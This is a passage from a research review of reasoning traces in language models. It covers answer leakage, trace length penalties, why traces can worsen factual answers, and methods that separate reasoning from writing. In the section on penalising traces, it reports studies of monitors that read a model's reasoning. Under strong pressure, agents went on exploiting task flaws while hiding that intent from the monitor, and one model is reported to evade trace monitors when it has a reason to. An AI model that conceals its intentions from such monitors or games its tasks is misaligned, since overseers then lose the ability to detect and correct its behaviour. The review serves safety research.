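Peng and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write traces for 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. They tried a plain prompt, an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end, a stronger version of that instruction, and a method in which the model first outlines abstract steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate". Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

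| Method | Lexical | Entropic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.5 | 55.9 | 37.0 |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 45.3 | 57.4 | 43.6 |
| Stronger instruction | 42.9 | 58.4 | 44.4 |
| Outline first | 30.8 | 47.2 | 34.1 |

Telling the model not to reveal the answer reduced copying but raised the other two scores. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and then think of little else, but the scores alone can't show that anything similar happens inside a model.

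The traces also differed in how useful they were as training data. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on the plain traces and 56.3 after training on those with an outline. On MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, it scored 38.2 with the plain traces, 33.0 with the stronger instruction and 39.4 with the outline. The outline may have helped by making the traces better organised, whether or not it made them less dependent on the answer.

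A high probabilistic score isn't always a bad sign. Rewritten in terms of perplexity, the score is:

probabilistic score = log₂ (perplexity of the answer without the trace / perplexity with it)

Wang, Que and colleagues improved their writing plans with a search that lowered perplexity and so raised this score, and the improved plans made better training material. A useful plan should make the text that follows it more predictable, so the score can't distinguish a good plan from a disguised copy of the answer. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning also makes an answer more predictable, and they treat only unusually high scores as suspicious.

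The three scores also can't measure how often a model rationalises in normal use. Peng and colleagues used traces the model wrote without seeing the answer as their standard for genuine reasoning, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that some of those traces are rationalisations too.

### Penalising what the model writes in its trace

A developer may want to penalise a model for writing in its trace that it is about to cheat. But the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the plan out of the trace.

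In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tested such pressure by rewarding agents for traces (also called chains of thought, or CoT) that a monitoring program found acceptable. A little pressure made the agents both more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents still exploited flaws in their tasks at a significant rate, but their traces no longer revealed the intention. The researchers recommend against strong pressure on traces, even if that leaves some bad behaviour the pressure might have removed.

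Google similarly avoids training directly against the programs that monitor traces or using their output as a training signal, according to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use what the monitors find to fix training tasks that a model can exploit, which removes the shortcut instead of punishing the model for mentioning it. Mowshowitz also reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its trace when it has a reason to, but then does worse on hard tasks.

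Such a rule is easy to break by mistake. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns that Anthropic's accidental training against the trace makes it harder to know how current models behave. People may miss misconduct, or a misleading trace may lead them to conclude wrongly that it was unintentional. The problem can also pass to later models if developers train them on the traces. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's own case for the safety of its models doesn't currently rely much on reading traces.

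### Penalising long traces

Developers also train models to write shorter traces, which saves time and money. A common way is to give the model several attempts at a problem and reward the shorter correct ones. Each response's length becomes a z-score, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

z = (length − average length) / standard deviation

If four correct responses are 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens long, their mean length is 700 tokens and the standard deviation is about 224, so their z-scores are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the reward falls as z rises, training favours the two shorter responses.

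This penalty encourages the model to omit anything it doesn't need to answer correctly, regardless of content. That could include a remark that a hint in the question gave the answer away. The shorter trace would lead to the same answer but explain it less completely.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* gives some support to this concern. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the trace can detect what the model is doing. It is a looser standard than trace faithfulness because the trace only has to reveal what the reader is looking for. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor, and the researchers list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. Monitorability held up on average in two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, but on science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the traces became shorter during training and monitorability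 fell.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* tests the z-score method on Qwen3-4B with maths problems. After training, the model took more shortcuts and refused more often to help with tasks that involved fraud or deception, but the experiment found no critically bad side effects. These results don't measure how well the model's traces reported what it did. The penalty counted tokens in both the trace and the answer. This does little harm when the answer is a number, but it would reward a model for leaving detail out of long writing.

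### Pressure that reaches the trace through the answer

A developer who never scores the trace can still change it. Among the threats to monitorability, *Monitoring Monitorability* includes indirect pressure from other stages of training. The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how this can happen. Suppose that the reward R depends only on the answer y. With ∇ for the direction in which to change the weights, the standard update is:

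∇ average reward = average of R(y) · [ ∇ log p(r | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, r) ]

The term with p(r | x) makes a trace more likely if the answer that followed it received a high reward. If a grader gives lower scores to answers with many caveats, traces that discuss doubts at length will become rarer because they tend to lead to such answers, even though the grader never receives the traces.

The term with p(y | x, r) trains the answer, but in an ordinary model the same weights also produce the trace. A habit the model learns for its answers, such as never mentioning a guess, can therefore spread to its reasoning.

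Giving the trace and the answer separate weights would stop this spread, because training the answer would no longer change the weights that write the trace. The pressure from the p(r | x) term would remain, since the trace writer would still learn to produce whatever led to well-rewarded answers. To remove that pressure too, a developer would have to exclude the trace from the update or reward it for something else, and the trace writer would then learn less about how to help with the task.

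### From short answers to long ones

Nearly all the causal tests used answers that consist of a letter, a number or a short list. The lists come closest to ordinary writing, because choosing whether to include Einstein in a list is a bit like choosing whether to mention a marriage in a biography. If a model's trace includes a decision to leave out the marriage, I expect the biography to omit it too. Hao and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing, but they see no reason to think models would disclose their reasons more readily there.

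A trace's influence on individual facts is harder to predict. A biography with sixty claims will probably contain many that don't appear in the trace, so reading the trace won't reveal where they came from. Each sentence also depends on the ones before it, so the trace may strongly affect the opening and the choice of topics but have less effect on a detail on the second page.

The measures of early commitment carry over poorly to long answers. The logit lens tracks a single correct answer, which a biography doesn't have. A model could be committed to the main events of a life before it writes any reasoning, without having settled on a wedding date. The probabilistic score does work on long answers, as Peng and colleagues used it, but it averages over all the tokens. It would therefore look the same whether a trace fixed a few important claims or made every sentence slightly more predictable.

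The danger of penalising traces probably does carry over, because it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. In the earlier example, the model wrote in its trace that forty "sounds about right" for the doctor's age, then gave forty as a fact. If training penalised traces for admitting to guesses, the model might stop writing that remark but still give the age as a fact.

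## Why might a trace make an answer worse?

The best-supported explanation is that the model writes something false in its trace and then repeats it in the answer. Researchers have also blamed the model's tendency to fill gaps in the source, training that rewards only correct final answers, attention diverted to the trace, longer answers, and tasks that require no reasoning. These explanations overlap, and several could apply to the same answer.

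Papoudakis and colleagues included some useful controls in the book experiments by giving the same writing model either an empty trace, its built-in trace, or a trace of questions and answers from a separate model.

### Wrong steps carried into the answer

A model draws its answer from p(y | x, r), so a false statement in the trace r becomes part of the input for the answer. The more statements a trace contains, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If a trace listed ten facts and each had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, about 40 percent of traces would contain at least one error. A smaller share of answers would be wrong, because the model can correct an error or leave it out of the answer.

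If this explanation is right, errors in the answer should appear in the trace first, and correcting the trace should correct the answer.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 factual questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. They read R1's responses and traced most of the errors to an incorrect reasoning step. But they looked only at questions where R1 did worse, so the sample can't show whether R1's reasoning causes more errors than it prevents.

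In the recall experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, traces with a false fact led to fewer right answers than traces without one, but they weren't always worse than no trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 26.4 percent of answers were right after a trace with a false fact, compared with 20.6 percent with thinking off. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 32.2 and 45.7 percent. These comparisons are rough because the two figures in each pair cover different mixes of questions. Still, a trace with an error may help on balance when the direct answer is usually wrong.

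Experiments that change the trace directly give stronger evidence. When Hao and colleagues inserted a decision into a model's trace, the answer usually matched it. Papoudakis and colleagues inserted helpful material instead, using questions and answers extracted from the human-written description. Agreement with that description (PRISMA) rose from 15.20 with no trace to 44.81. Some rise was inevitable because the trace contained the facts being scored, but its size suggests that the writer relies heavily on the trace and would presumably rely on wrong facts too.

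None of these experiments measured how many of the unsupported claims in a long answer, such as a character description, had already appeared in the built-in trace.

### Filling gaps in the source

Some false statements in a trace come from misreading the source, and others from adding to it. Suppose a chapter never explains why the doctor left the army. The trace describes a wound as the most likely reason, and the answer then presents it as fact.

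Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that built-in traces add unsupported details of this kind. Yuan and Zhang call this "creative gap-filling" and blame it for the loss of faithfulness they saw at higher reasoning effort. If they are right, a trace should lower the share of supported claims, especially when the source leaves out many details.

The results on books only partly fit this explanation. Supported claims fell by about three points when software selected the passages that mention a character (Coref-32k), but by only 0.14 points when a keyword search selected them (BM25-32k), even though both methods give the model disconnected passages with many gaps. In descriptions written after the built-in trace, 78 percent of words were distinct, compared with 71 percent after an empty trace. Papoudakis and colleagues see this more varied vocabulary as a possible sign of extra details, but it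 could also be a difference in style.

Yuan and Zhang illustrate the problem with a how-to article on cutting vegetables. The article recommends pieces two to three inches long for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. GPT-4.1 summarised the article in chunks, merged the results, and applied the cooking length to every piece, probably because the procedure split up the article and lost a condition. The reasoning models in the same study stayed relatively close to the wording of the source, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were filling gaps.

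*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test. The researchers wrote requests that a model can fulfil only with a particular software tool, such as one that looks up the current time in a village, and then withheld the tool. The right response is to admit that the tool is missing. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table gives the share of responses in which the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one, first with thinking off and then on.

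| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 → 5.4% | 36.2 → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 → 8.8% | 46.6 → 50.7% |

All four rates rose, by between four and 61 responses out of the 296 requests in each test. Only the largest increase is clearly more than noise, and it comes from one model on one test.

A missing tool is like a missing fact in a document, since the model has to notice that it lacks something. But thinking doesn't always make a model more likely to act or answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that had to decide whether to intervene or hold back intervened almost every time without its reasoning. In the factual tests with refusals, some models attempted more questions after thinking and others attempted fewer.

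### Training that rewards only the final answer

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspected that training on maths and code had made reasoning models less accurate in long factual answers. Such training usually rewards a correct final result regardless of how the model reached it, so a trace that makes two false claims and reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as a sound one.

How training could explain a loss depends on what the study compares. When researchers switch the trace on and off in one model, both sets of answers come from the same training. So if training caused Qwen3-8B's worse character descriptions with the trace on, the model must have learned to write harmful traces or to use traces badly. When a study compares two different models, training could also have made the answers worse directly.

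Li and Ng compared six groups of models with and without reasoning training and found that the reasoning-trained models made more errors on all three factual tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0 percent truthfully and R1 answered 45.2 percent truthfully. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7 percent, and a model of the same size trained on R1's output scored 6.9 percent.

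The gaps between the smaller models look too large to be explained by a loss of knowledge. On HaluEval, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The model trained on R1's output scored 11.6, and even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 38.4. Scores that far below chance suggest many responses contained no usable choice, for instance because the model ran out of space or ignored the format.

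Li and Ng also give a mathematical account of why outcome-only rewards might cause errors. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, which earns 1, while a wrong one earns 0. Let g be the update that a correct answer produces. Most of the time a weak model receives no update at all, and occasionally it receives g:

average update = p · g
variance = p(1 − p) · ‖g‖²
standard deviation / size of average = √[(1 − p) / p]

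As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the ratio of noise to signal rises from 1 to about 10. Li and Ng call the variance itself "extremely high" when p is small, but the variance, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 over the same range. They argue that a model with a small p has to keep trying varied outputs to find a rewarded one, and that this randomness leads to more false statements. They add that a model that has become certain of a wrong answer will never try the right one, so it receives no signal to change.

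These arguments apply to any output with a right-or-wrong reward, whether or not it includes a trace, so they don't explain why a trace in particular would make an answer worse. Also, getting stuck on a wrong answer explains why a model fails to improve, but not why it becomes worse than it was before training.

The remedy that Li and Ng tested is more informative than the theory. It adds a score for each sentence of the reasoning, based on a document that contains the relevant facts. A supported sentence gets 1, a contradicted one −1, and a neutral one 0. For N sentences with scores f₁, f₂ and so on:

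reward = answer score + (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

When a model reaches a correct answer after four sentences of reasoning, the reward is 2 if the document supports all four sentences, and 0.75 if it supports one, contradicts two and doesn't address the last. A reward based only on the outcome would be 1 in both cases. The method also reverses the training signal for contradicted sentences in otherwise good responses, so the model learns to avoid those sentences in particular.

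With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 36.7 to 54.0 percent, and its score on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, rose from 73.2 to 89.4. Responses were about as long as with ordinary training, but a larger share of their reasoning had support. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to make a model less truthful, and the choice of reward seems to matter a great deal.

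Yin and colleagues isolated the effect of the trace more directly. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with the same data, reward and settings. One had to think before acting, and the other acted straight away. The last column is the score on ordinary tool tasks.

| Version | Invented tools when it had none | Misuse with an irrelevant tool | Tool-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
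| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The difference between 41.4 and 90.2 percent is far too large to be chance, and Yin and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning step. But the thinking version also became much better at using tools, which could also explain the difference, because a model that has learned to call tools successfully may call them when it shouldn't. Comparing the two versions at the same tool-task score would help separate these explanations.

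A general decline in following instructions probably isn't the cause, since the thinking version's score on IFEval fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 percent. Explicitly telling the model not to use tools that the prompt doesn't provide lowered the 90.2 percent figure only to 87.5. Preference training lowered it to 55.8, but the tool-task score fell to 0.34.

Yin and colleagues found that training only on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also made the model invent more tools. This training changed the model's internal activity more on tool requests than on maths problems. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet explain why the model invents more tools.

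### A model without reasoning training

To test whether reasoning training is the only cause of the problem, Papoudakis and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B, which has no built-in trace. They prompted it to reason between think markers before describing a character from BookWorm. Each cell gives the score without this reasoning, then with it.

| Measure | Coref-32k | Lead-128k |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human description (PRISMA) | 13.65 → 11.90 | 11.76 → 11.16 |
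| Answers to questions about it | 12.49 → 11.11 | 11.78 → 10.67 |
| Overlap in named entities | 27.93 → 25.60 | 26.39 → 25.66 |
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) | 16.20 → 15.49 | 15.99 → 15.16 |

Gemma's descriptions got worse on all four measures with both methods, so a trace can worsen descriptions even when the model wasn't trained to write long traces. But these measures compare the answer with a human text, and the test didn't measure what share of the claims the book supports. Gemma may have chosen different facts without inventing more.

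Gemma and Qwen3 could also have got worse for different reasons. A model that has never practised writing traces may be bad at it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that, on a different task, thinking mode raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, while a prompt to reason lowered Llama 3.1's from 30.02 to 27.38 percent. On a second test set, however, reasoning raised Llama's score from 12.80 to 36.29 percent, so the contrast is not consistent across test sets. The Gemma result rules out little beyond the idea that built-in reasoning training is the only cause of worse descriptions.

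### Attention drawn away from the source

Attention is the calculation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each earlier token j gets a score s_j, and the model turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share on the source = Σ exp(s_j) over source tokens / Σ exp(s_j) over all earlier tokens

A trace adds terms to the bottom of this fraction, so the source's share falls even if the source tokens' scores stay the same. *Look on Demand* (2026) describes this dilution in models that reason about images.

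Dilution matters less when the source is longer. If every token had the same attention score, adding a 270-token trace to a 50-token instruction would reduce the instruction's share of attention from 100 to 16 percent. Adding the same trace to 32,000 tokens of a novel would reduce the novel's share only to 99 percent. For the trace to take 30 percent of the attention away from the novel, each trace token would need about 50 times the weight of a source token. That is possible, since a trace is recent and on topic, but the loss would then come mainly from the higher weight on trace tokens rather than from their number.

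In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured attention on a text task. They marked the parts of each prompt that state a requirement, such as a word limit, and averaged the attention these tokens received while the model wrote its answer. This average was usually lower after a reasoning step than without one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger when reasoning had made the model break a requirement.

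Some of that fall must come from dilution, since the prompts are short and the reasoning adds a lot of text. Dilution alone doesn't easily explain why the fall was larger in the failed cases, because Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and success. So there may be a real effect, but the evidence is a correlation, and a model that has already started to ignore a requirement would also give it less attention.

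*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) avoids the dilution problem by measuring the raw scores s_j. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it, the scores for an important conclusion in the reasoning fell steadily as more text separated it from the answer. This suggests that early conclusions in a trace can become harder to use as the trace gets longer. The finding is less relevant to a novel in the prompt, because most of the novel is already thousands of tokens away before the trace begins.

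More attention to instructions isn't always better, either. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) examined maths problems with extra instructions and found that seven models attended more to the instructions in failed responses than in successful ones. Perhaps the instructions distracted those models from the maths.

Gekhman and colleagues came closest to a causal test, because their filler traces ("Let me think." repeated many times) added text without adding false content. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped steadily less as its length grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, so too much intervening text can apparently do some harm by itself. But those questions had no source document, and the traces in the book experiments were only a few hundred tokens long.

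Studies of images report more striking results. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) compared attention from the answer to the image and to the trace, and found that less than 4 percent went to the image. Rates of invented content in the trace and the answer were strongly correlated (above 0.96), and steps that made loose associations contained about five times as many inventions as other steps. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) also found that attention to the image fell as reasoning got longer, but attention to the instruction rose, whereas it fell in the text experiments by Li and colleagues. Findings about images may therefore not carry over to documents, and they are at most a reason to run the same measurements on long texts.

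### Longer answers and longer traces

A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. This explains part of the drop in compliance with instructions such as "use no commas", where Senthil Kumar found that most of the drop disappeared among answers of similar length. It may also explain part of QwQ-32B's lower precision on biographies.

Length doesn't explain the losses on character descriptions, at least on BookWorm with retrieved passages, where Papoudakis and colleagues reported the lengths of traces and descriptions. The "trained" question-answer traces come from a model trained to write them with reinforcement learning.

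| Trace | Tokens in trace | Distinct words in trace | Tokens in description | Distinct words in description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | – | 111 | 71% |
| Built-in | 270 | 60% | 109 | 78% |
| Question-answer, untrained | 391 | 36% | 118 | 73% |
| Question-answer, trained | 535 | 31% | 111 | 71% |

Descriptions averaged 109 tokens after the built-in trace and 111 after an empty one, so extra length can't be the cause. Those written after the built-in trace could still have contained more claims in about the same length, which would fit their more varied vocabulary. Counting the claims in each description would show whether they did.

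The lengths also cover only one set-up. Agreement with human descriptions dropped most for the newer novels when the prompt contained 128,000 tokens of the book. The generated descriptions in that set-up also mentioned fewer of the right people and places, but were no less faithful to the book. Shorter descriptions would produce this pattern.

In the same table, the question-answer traces were longer than the built-in ones but gave better results, which is evidence against the idea that length alone makes a trace harmful. The results were mixed with Coref-32k, where question-answer traces improved the answers to questions about the human description but lowered the share of supported claims compared with an empty trace. That share was 52.6 percent with an empty trace, 51.2 with trained question-answer traces, 50.6 with untrained ones and 49.9 with the built-in trace, which was the shortest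 of the three non-empty kinds.

More question-answer pairs didn't reliably help either. When Papoudakis and colleagues dropped the explanations and question types from the format, the model wrote about 15 pairs per trace instead of 9, and PRISMA fell from 14.45 to 13.71. The content of a trace seems to matter more than its length.

Other tests of trace length gave conflicting results. Senthil Kumar found only weak correlations between length and success, positive for some kinds of instruction and negative for others. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) sorted medical questions by the length of the model's reasoning and found that reasoning lowered scores by a larger percentage where it was longer. But those questions were also harder, since the models did worse on them even without reasoning. Measuring the loss as a percentage of the score without reasoning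 exaggerates it on hard questions. A four-point drop counts as 5 percent from a score of 80 but 10 percent from a score of 40.

### Tasks with nothing to derive

Yuan and Zhang point out that summarizing a text requires compression, while solving a maths problem requires derivation. A trace lets a model use one result to reach the next, which doesn't help when a task has no intermediate results. This explanation predicts that traces will produce large gains on problems with several steps and little or no gain on summaries and descriptions.

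The larger gains on questions that combine two facts fit this prediction, but the gains on single-fact questions don't. Thinking also made Qwen3-8B's summaries of conversations more complete, although summarizing a conversation requires compression, just as summarizing a novel does.

Even where the explanation holds, it accounts only for a trace that doesn't help. If the answer gets worse, something else must be making it worse, such as a false statement in the trace.

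### What a trace can add

The opposing account is that traces help with long answers too, by letting the model plan, recall facts and check its work. There is some evidence for each. Thinking made models better at following instructions that required planning, such as reaching a word count. It also helped models recall facts they had stored, and it made Qwen3 models better at finding false statements in a text.

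Calderon and colleagues considered three ways in which thinking might help a model give the right fact:

- It might make the answers more varied. The model would then be right at least once in many attempts, but it wouldn't become reliably right.
- It might let the model work out the fact from others. From knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk, a model could infer where the band first played. This could work even for a fact that the model never stored.
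- It might help the model find a fact that it has stored but can't produce directly. Only stored facts would benefit.

The results fit recall best, because thinking recovered a much larger share of the facts a model had stored than of those it hadn't. More varied answers wouldn't explain this difference, since a model had to be right in most of its attempts.

The same process can produce both the benefits and the harms of a trace. A model that lists related facts to help it recall an answer will sometimes list a false one, and a plan can include a topic that the source doesn't cover. Whether a trace improves an answer depends on how often it supplies something the model would have missed and how often it introduces an error.

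That balance may change as models improve. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helped less capable models more, probably because stronger ones recall more without it. In the trivia tests by Wang and colleagues, thinking likewise corrected somewhat fewer answers in the largest Qwen3 model than in the smallest, but it made at least as many right answers wrong. If newer models follow the same trend, thinking will help less with easy facts but will still introduce errors.

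*Why2Speak* suggests that tests of these accounts should separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of disrupting its format. Replacing the model's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of its decisions than removing part of the reasoning did, so some of the change came from disrupting the format. When the model kept the first half of its real reasoning, its decisions moved back towards the original ones. The content therefore had a modest effect, which an experiment that only deleted the reasoning would have overstated.

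### How the explanations compare

In the table, "not separated" means that the experiments so far can't tell the explanation apart from at least one other.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps carry over | Errors appear in the trace first, and changing the trace changes the answer | Well supported for short answers and lists; likely for long ones, but nobody has counted how many errors carry over |
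| The trace fills gaps in the source | More unsupported additions, especially where information is missing | Plausible, with mixed results on books; **not separated** from misreading the source |
| Training rewards only the final answer | Harm grows with such training and shrinks when training also rewards true steps | Probably contributes, but the Gemma test counts against it as the only cause; **not separated** from greater skill and eagerness in using tools |
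| The trace draws attention from the source | Less attention to the source leads to more errors, even if the trace is accurate | Attention to instructions does fall, but its effect on long answers is untested; **not separated** from the influence of the trace's content |
| Answers get longer | The harm disappears among answers of equal length | Explains much of the loss on exact-form instructions, but not the loss on BookWorm with retrieved passages |
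| Answers attempt more claims | More claims per answer, including more false ones | Possible even at equal length; **not separated** from gap-filling |
| Traces are too long | Longer traces do more harm, whatever they contain | Unlikely for traces of a few hundred tokens; very long filler does reduce the benefit |
| The task has nothing to derive | No gain on summaries or single facts | Contradicted by gains on both, and explains a missing benefit but not a loss |
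| Traces help with planning, recall and checking | Gains on long plans, hard-to-recall facts and specific claims | Well supported, and compatible with all the harms above |

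## Does separating reasoning from writing give better answers?

Separating reasoning from writing has improved answers in several experiments, but not in every set-up, and most of these experiments also changed other things. Papoudakis and colleagues used one run of a model to write notes for another. *Only Say What You Know* trains a model to mark the doubtful steps in its reasoning trace and keep them out of the answer. Other researchers have applied format rules only after the reasoning ends, put retrieved passages inside the trace, or used reasoning to check a finished text.

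### A reasoner and a writer

In Papoudakis and colleagues' method, a reasoner reads the book in chunks of up to 16,000 tokens. For each chunk, it lists items about one character, or returns "None" if the chunk doesn't mention them. Each item has a question, an explanation of one or two sentences, an answer of one to four words, and a type (role, relationship, personality, event or other). In one item about John Montraville, from the novel *Charlotte Temple*, the question is what his profession is, the explanation is that the text calls him a lieutenant, the answer is "Soldier", and the type is "role".

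A program joins the lists and places them between the writer's think markers. The writer also receives the book's text, or the part the set-up provides, and starts writing the description immediately.

No one had written such lists to train on, so Papoudakis and colleagues extracted reference items from the human-written descriptions. They then trained the reasoner with reinforcement learning and this reward:

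precision = trace items that the reference supports / all trace items
recall = reference items that the trace supports / all reference items
reward = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If 3 of a trace's 10 items match the reference and the trace covers 2 of the 5 reference items, precision is 0.3, recall is 0.4 and the reward is 0.34.

The reward scores only the trace, so training doesn't require running the writer or grading whole descriptions. But the trace is compared with a human description rather than the book, so a true item that the description leaves out counts as an error. The reasoner therefore learns what people tend to mention about characters rather than how to be faithful to the source.

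### Where question-answer traces helped

The table compares the descriptions Qwen3-8B writes after an empty trace, a trace from the untrained reasoner, and a trace from the trained one. An asterisk marks a result that differs significantly from the empty-trace result.

| Books and method | Agreement with the human description (PRISMA) | Claims that the book supports |
|---|---|---|
| BookWorm, BM25-32k | 17.09 / 17.84 / 18.38* | 58.58 / 59.96* / 59.90* |
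| BookWorm, Coref-32k | 19.11 / 18.63* / 19.49 | 52.58 / 50.60* / 51.23* |
| BookWorm, Hierarchical-16k | 19.99 / 19.82 / 18.94* | 70.57 / 70.74 / 67.92* |
| BookWorm, Incremental-16k | 17.64 / 16.80* / 16.59* | 69.68 / 68.20* / 66.05* |
| BookWorm, Lead-128k | 17.02 / 19.32* / 19.30* | 69.29 / 71.55* / 70.51* |
| CroSS, Coref-32k | 23.13 / 21.88* / 22.63* | 50.01 / 49.63 / 49.70 |
| CroSS, Lead-128k | 22.22 / 23.72* / 23.78* | 66.39 / 68.57* / 68.09* |

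The traces helped most with Lead-128k, which puts 128,000 tokens of the book in the writer's prompt. PRISMA rose from 17.02 to 19.30 on BookWorm, and the descriptions became more faithful to the source on both collections. With Incremental-16k, the trained traces lowered PRISMA from 17.64 to 16.59 and reduced the share of supported claims by 3.6 points. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the writer struggles to fit new items into an unfinished description in every round.

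Training the reasoner did not change the PRISMA score with Lead-128k, which was 19.32 for the untrained version. The untrained reasoner and the writer are the same Qwen3-8B model, so a second pass by one model was enough to produce the gain. In five of the seven rows, the trained traces led to slightly or clearly fewer supported claims than the untrained ones, as one might expect from a reward that doesn't depend on the book.

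Training the writer didn't help much either. When Papoudakis and colleagues trained it on human descriptions without a trace, its wording moved closer to those descriptions, but its PRISMA score with Coref-32k fell from 19.11 to 17.46. With trained traces, training the writer left the score almost unchanged at 19.32.

Gemma-3-12B showed a similar pattern. Untrained question-answer traces raised its PRISMA score from 11.76 to 13.12 with Lead-128k but lowered it from 13.65 to 13.10 with Coref-32k. Prompting Gemma to reason freely had lowered the score in both set-ups, so the form of the reasoning matters.

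### What the ablations can tell apart

A question-answer trace has a different structure from a built-in trace, is based on chunk-by-chunk reading, and comes from a separate run. The method changes all three at once, so its results can't show how much the separation contributes.

Chunking may explain much of the gain with Lead-128k. With that method, the writer must find a character's story in 128,000 tokens at once, while the reasoner reads at most 16,000 at a time. Hierarchical-16k also reads the book in chunks, and with an empty trace it scored 19.99 on PRISMA, higher than any version with question-answer traces. The trace may therefore help Lead-128k mainly by giving the writer the results of a more careful reading.

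Papoudakis and colleagues varied some parts of the method, using Coref-32k on a separate set of BookWorm examples. "Match with reference" is the F1 score used as the reward.

| Trace | Items | Match with reference | PRISMA | Answers to questions about the human description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | – | 15.20 | 14.42 |
| Untrained, no chunks | 6.5 | 16.50 | 14.02 | 14.03 |
| Untrained, in chunks | 8.6 | 16.27 | 14.45 | 14.45 |
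| The same without types | 11.4 | 13.95 | 13.41 | 14.34 |
| The same without explanations | 12.1 | 15.26 | 14.34 | 15.01 |
| Questions only | 13.4 | – | 14.02 | 14.22 |
| Trained, in chunks | 11.1 | 16.96 | 15.25 | 14.79 |

On PRISMA, chunking added 0.4 points to the score, the question types 1.0 and training 0.8. Removing the answers and explanations from the trace, leaving only the questions, lowered the score by just 0.4 points. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude from this drop that the answers are essential, but it is so small that the writer apparently got few facts from the trace that it couldn't find in the passages.

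A more basic problem with these ablations is that no version beat the empty trace by more than 0.05 points on PRISMA. They test the method's parts in a set-up where it barely works, and there are no matching ablations for Lead-128k, where it does work. Two controls would help a lot. One would put the same items in the writer's prompt instead of between its think markers. The other would have the writer produce such items itself, in the same stream as the description.

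The PRISMA score of 44.81 mentioned earlier is only an upper bound, because it used a trace taken from the human description itself, and anyone who already had such a trace wouldn't need the method. It does show how much the trained reasoner could still improve. Only 15 percent of the trained reasoner's items matched the reference, and its items covered only 19 percent of the reference.

A separate reasoner can also repeat the writer's mistakes instead of correcting them. One trace includes the claim that Montraville discovers Charlotte's infidelity when he finds her in bed with his friend Belcour, but according to the human description, Belcour deceived him. In the description written from this trace, Montraville discovers Charlotte's relationship with Belcour. The description written without a trace also contains the misreading, referring to her "betrayal".

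### Marking doubtful steps

Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, is for long answers from memory. It lets the model explore freely in its trace but trains it to write the answer from the steps it considers reliable. The researchers built the training data in four steps:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for each of 5,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads.
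2. VeriScore splits each step of the trace into claims and checks them against search results. The step's score is the share of its claims that the results support.
3. A step gets the label "reliable" if its score reaches a threshold τ, and "unreliable" if it doesn't. Steps with nothing to check get a label of their own.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer. It keeps what the reliable steps support, softens or drops what depends on unreliable ones, and adds nothing new.

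In a check of 1,000 examples, rewriting the answers raised their factual precision from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. GPT-5 judged that the original trace and answer fully supported 96 percent of the rewritten answers.

The model then learns to produce the labelled trace and the rewritten answer. With c for the labels and ỹ for the rewritten answer, the quantity that training reduces is:

loss = −log p(r, c | x) − log p(ỹ | x, r, c)

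The term with p(r, c | x) trains the model to label its own steps, and the term with p(ỹ | x, r, c) trains it to answer in line with those labels. After training, the model predicts the labels without a search.

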